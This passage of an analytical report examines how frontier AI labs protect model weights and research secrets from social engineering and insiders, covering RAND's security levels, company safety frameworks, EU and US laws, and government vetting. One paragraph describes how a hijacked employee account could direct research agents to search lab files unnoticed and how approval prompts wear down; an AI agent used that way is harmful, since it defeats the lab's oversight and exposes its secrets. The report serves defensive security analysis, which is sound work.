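The main defence is to separate projects, so that people on one cannot read another's documents, code and chat. This doesn't make anyone harder to fool, but it reduces what each deceived person can give away. In a lab of 1,000 researchers split into 20 equal projects, the typical researcher's account would expose about a twentieth of the secrets instead of all of them. The accounts of leaders who oversee several projects, and of their assistants, would still expose a great deal. A lab can also delete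 old chat messages and stop transcribing sensitive meetings. Both steps take little effort and would have left the forum hacker and Cathedral with less to find.

### What the barriers cost

Protecting the weights slows down relatively few people. Most researchers can work through an interface, and the few engineers who need the files themselves are the ones the lab most wants to monitor. The larger expense is building the interface and keeping it reliable. Even if the protections took 15 minutes out of an eight-hour day for each of 1,000 researchers, the lab would lose about 3 per cent of their time, equivalent to roughly 11 days of progress a year. That delay would matter to a lab in a close race, but it still seems worth accepting to make theft many times harder, particularly if it shrinks as the tools improve.

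Separating projects has greater drawbacks, which are hard to see because they come from conversations that never take place. If one team finds a way to train models 10 per cent more cheaply, and another team that spends $400 million a year on training hears of it three months late, the delay wastes about $10 million. Two teams may also spend months on the same dead end, or a dangerous result may go unnoticed because the person who would have recognised it was not allowed to read about it. Separation particularly hampers safety researchers, who often need to look into everyone else's work.

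Restricting access to research also protects less than restricting access to weights, because most methods will eventually spread through departing staff and independent discovery. A lab would probably do best to restrict the few results that would help a rival most, for as long as they remain ahead of what others know, and leave ordinary research open to its own staff. The weights justify stricter treatment because a thief can use them immediately and the lab cannot take them back.

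A lab that considers only its own interests is likely to protect its model weights too little. When security slows research, the lab bears all of the loss, but much of the harm from a stolen model that can attack computer systems would fall on other people. Its competitors have the same incentives, and no lab wants to be the only one to slow down.

The growing use of AI agents in research also increases what an attacker can gain from one employee's account. Delaney and colleagues point out that models meant to automate AI research need extensive access to a company's code, training systems and computing power. If an employee's agents can read whatever the employee can, and work all night, then someone who has taken over the account can have them search the lab's files in a way that looks like ordinary research. A lab can give agents narrower permissions than their owners and have them ask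 a human for anything beyond that. But each request slows the agents down, and an employee who approves dozens a day will soon stop reading them.

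## What security standards, company policies and laws require

The main AI laws mostly require a frontier lab to write a security plan and follow it, and they leave the plan's contents largely to the lab. None of them specifies how to check who is phoning the lab's help desk. The most detailed advice comes from RAND, which cannot enforce it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods against real targets. Social engineering is one of the 38, grouped with guessed and exposed passwords, but deception also helps with many of the others, such as bribery, planting job candidates and getting into a building.

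RAND also says that recruiting an insider is easier than most people assume, because the recruiter can hide their work for a foreign government and pose as someone whose aims the employee shares. For example, a recruiter might approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and pose as a campaigner with a plan to slow it down. An employee recruited this way betrays the lab willingly but is wrong about who benefits, so a lab cannot neatly separate disloyal staff from deceived ones.

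Each of the five levels is meant to stop one kind of attacker, and includes everything required at the levels below it:

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources | Main demands concerning staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic training for new employees, a second sign-in factor |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular training on social engineering, simulated phishing, hardware security keys for access to weights |
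| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Background checks on everyone, repeated screening of people with access, two-person approval |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Closer monitoring of people with access, occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Physical protection for executives and people handling sensitive material, nobody alone with the system |

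RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. This gap also matters for social engineering, because an outsider with a stolen account has an insider's access. A lab at SL2 uses training and security keys to prevent these attacks but has few defenses for when one succeeds. The keys probably provide most of the protection, given how little phishing training achieved at UC San Diego Health.

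At SL3 a lab has to assume that an attacker is already inside. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights through a connection that limits how much data can leave, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The lab also gives outside testers an employee's login, which is a good way to test how far an attacker could get after deceiving an employee.

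Some experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about SL4 and SL5 as a whole. A few thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

Two rules at the higher levels make deception harder. At SL4, changes to the software that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without the wait, an intruder who had taken over two employees' accounts could propose a harmful change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL5, lost keys cannot be recovered, so an impostor has no recovery procedure to abuse, but a lab that loses a key permanently loses the data that key protects. Ordinary staff accounts need a way to recover access,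 and NIST's guidelines provide for one.

RAND also requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. As with two approvers, the extra layers add little if they can fail together. For example, if one administrator can grant access through all four layers at SL4, an attacker needs to deceive only that person.

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and never meant its benchmarks to be a complete standard. Gekker and colleagues estimated in 2026 that labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would need government help and take at least five years, until 2031 or later. RAND has convened a task force of labs, government security experts and academics to specify what SL5 would involve in practice.

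### Levels for research secrets

RAND's first report covered only model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale to the methods and know-how behind the models. They consulted 20 experts, listed 44 ways of stealing such secrets, and defined five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) for labs to apply in addition to their protection of the weights.

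Past progress is a good reason to take the theft of unpublished methods seriously. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power, if none of those improvements had leaked or appeared elsewhere in the meantime.

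The experts rated social engineering as feasible even for the weakest attackers, defined on RAND's scale as one person with a few days and $1,000. They gave the same rating to exposed passwords and the risk from former employees. Their greatest concern was human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in conversation). Elicitation is one of six attack methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to the original list, mainly because a person can pass on a research method by talking.

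The first two levels are mostly basic good practice. ISL2 adds training, exit procedures for departing staff, protection for whistleblowers, and an informal rule that sensitive research stays within the teams that need it. At ISL3 the lab formally divides its secrets into compartments, screens new employees and uses software to look for unusual behaviour.

The upper levels would change working life at a lab. At ISL4, employees report relationships, submit publications for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel. Their employer may also plant false information to trace leaks, for instance by giving each person a slightly different version of a document. For the most sensitive secrets, ISL5 requires staff to have government clearance or an equivalent check, and it forbids remote work. The measures also include living quarters on site.

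A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its research. Protecting weights at level 4 and research at level 2 would often be sensible, because the upper levels restrict many more people when applied to research. The experts who wanted strict measures and those who stressed their drawbacks generally agreed that such measures were burdensome but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that burden.

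### What the companies promise

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Companies revise them often, so the 2025 versions indicate their approach but may differ from the current wording.

The five main developers defined their security commitments in different ways. xAI committed to stopping theft by a "motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI listed controls such as restricted access and independent security audits, without tying them to a RAND level. Meta let only a small group of experts access its most dangerous models and promised protection against theft as far as was "technically feasible and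 commercially practicable". Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, to protect against most attackers short of states that specifically target the company.

The frameworks differ in how they cover insiders. Google DeepMind's uses RAND's scale, which covers them from SL3 upwards but not at SL2. xAI's phrase could include an employee acting alone, though it seems written with outside hackers in mind. OpenAI and Meta promised to restrict access, which helps against both disloyal and deceived staff. None of the five frameworks appears to describe how an employee should verify an unusual instruction.

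Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger it. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to "systems that process model weights". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, argued that this change might significantly reduce the required security. If many researchers have such access, the exception covers a large share of the people an attacker would most want to recruit.

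Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 on the general grounds that testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This is a fair argument about a state with its own weapons laboratories, but a poor one about an insider, who could sell or publish the model even without a use for it. The change does not show that Anthropic's defences got weaker, because a company can do more than it promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again, separating what it would do on its own from what it thought all leading developers should do.

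Outsiders have few ways to check whether AI companies follow their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised.

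These scores cover all the risks in the frameworks, not only theft, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the subject.

The frameworks also allow companies to lower their standards together. Several measured risk relative to competitors, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This makes some sense because protecting one lab's model achieves little if a thief can take an equally good one from another, but no lab will improve if each waits for the others.

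### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

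A company that follows the Code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". It must run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. To counter social engineering, the Code requires companies to filter suspicious e-mails. Filtering would have helped against the SugarGh0st messages sent to OpenAI work accounts, but it does not protect against phone calls, LinkedIn messages or meetings with someone posing as a founder.

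California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording clearly covers employees, but the law sets no minimum standard.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 1.3 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. This may discourage precise promises. A lab that promised to "call back before every account reset" could break the law whenever a help-desk worker forgot, whereas a promise to "use appropriate identity checks" would let it defend almost anything. Publishing the frameworks puts some pressure on labs to be more precise, because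 customers and researchers can compare them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its most useful addition is a 72-hour deadline for companies to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

### What nobody has to do

Labs could satisfy all these texts and still be easy to deceive. This table compares their specific requirements on four measures that would help against impersonation:

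| Text | Confirming unusual instructions | Help-desk identity checks | Impersonation tests | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (voluntary) | Two-person approval for the most sensitive actions, from SL3 | None specified | Simulated phishing, from SL2 | Severe breaches, to the police and others affected, from SL2 |
| EU Code | None specified | None specified | Only general security testing | Serious security breaches, within five days |
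| SB 53 | None | None | None | Weight theft that causes death or injury, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | None | None | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab would apparently have no duty under that law to tell California if a foreign state copied its best model and used it for research. The EU Code does cover such a theft, and a signatory would have to inform the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

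Past incidents suggest that labs would not have to report most successful deceptions either. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 took discussions of research, not weights, and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would not have required a report. It also would not have required one about the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission. The EU Code might apply to either case, depending on whether the AI Office considered it a serious breach relating to a model. A lab would almost certainly not report an impostor who fooled a help desk but got no further to anyone, although other labs would have good reason to want to know.

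Gekker and colleagues propose an information-sharing centre for AI companies, like those that banks and electricity companies already have. It would also collect reports of near misses. Some leading labs already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Companies may fear that sharing more will expose them to lawsuits, embarrassment or accusations of collusion, so Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for reports made in good faith. The centre would be a tempting target for attackers because it would hold a list of methods that work.

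One decent argument against writing detailed procedures into law is that attackers' tools change quickly, as the vocal challenges for suspicious callers showed. RAND also warned that a very prescriptive framework can make a company focus on its checklist instead of its own weaknesses. For example, help desk staff who are legally required to ask five questions may stop assessing the caller once they have asked them.

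A regulator could require tests instead of procedures, leaving each lab to choose its own defences. Hired testers would phone the help desk posing as locked-out employees, send staff fake instructions from executives, and report how often they succeeded. The tests would need a fairly large number of attempts, because a lab that stopped all of 50 could still have a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent. Testers are also likely to be less inventive than a good attacker, so passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

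### Clearances and government help

Some experts want governments to vet lab staff as they vet people who handle military secrets. The usual background check covers criminal records and past employers. Investigators for a US security clearance also examine a person's debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment. They sometimes use a polygraph test, and lying to them can be a crime.

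Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could vet AI researchers. It could extend formal clearances to those in sensitive posts, or it could carry out only selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The strongest argument for government vetting is that a government has information no employer can get. For example, the FBI might know that an applicant's former business partner works for an intelligence service. Cleared employees could also read classified warnings about who is targeting them.

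The experts RAND consulted ranked this idea only tenth for cost-effectiveness, which seems about right. RAND's examples of successful spies include Ana Montes, who worked for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. Both had passed government vetting. A clearance also doesn't help an honest employee recognise someone impersonating a colleague, and it may make others slower to question someone who has one.

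The records that vetting produces are also a target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. RAND notes that the breach is thought to have begun with social engineering. Such records list the debts, relationships and relatives abroad that an intelligence recruiter would most like to know about, so a similar database of AI researchers would be extremely valuable to the states that vetting is meant to guard against.

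The biggest drawback may be the effect on hiring. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, and a large share of leading researchers at US institutions come from abroad. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict rules could slow research, make labs less attractive to talented people and leave them dependent on a few cleared employees. Labs would avoid most of these problems if they limited the checks to the few dozen people who can copy weights or change others' access, but not if they extended them to everyone who knows a research secret, which may be a thousand people.

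Other kinds of government help have fewer drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues suggest that security agencies test labs' defences with methods that private testers lack, share intelligence about current threats, and provide secure sites for the most sensitive computing. They also propose subsidies, tax incentives or government contracts that require a certain security level, because companies have only a weak incentive to pay for SL5 themselves.

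The main objection to government help is that a government that pays for a lab's data centre and vets its staff gains a strong say in what the lab does. The order to withdraw Fable 5 showed that officials are willing to use the powers they have. Foreign customers might trust such a lab less. Taxpayers could also pay for protection that very rich companies would have bought anyway, particularly at SL3 and SL4, which Gekker and colleagues think private money can cover. An independent auditor and a published agreement would reduce these problems, though secrecy about the defences would limit how much either could reveal.

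A government could help at almost no cost by giving each lab a short list of officials who may issue urgent orders, with callback numbers, and promising never to penalise a lab for the few minutes a check takes. Labs could then reliably verify an official demand, and a forger could no longer use a short deadline as a reason to skip the call.
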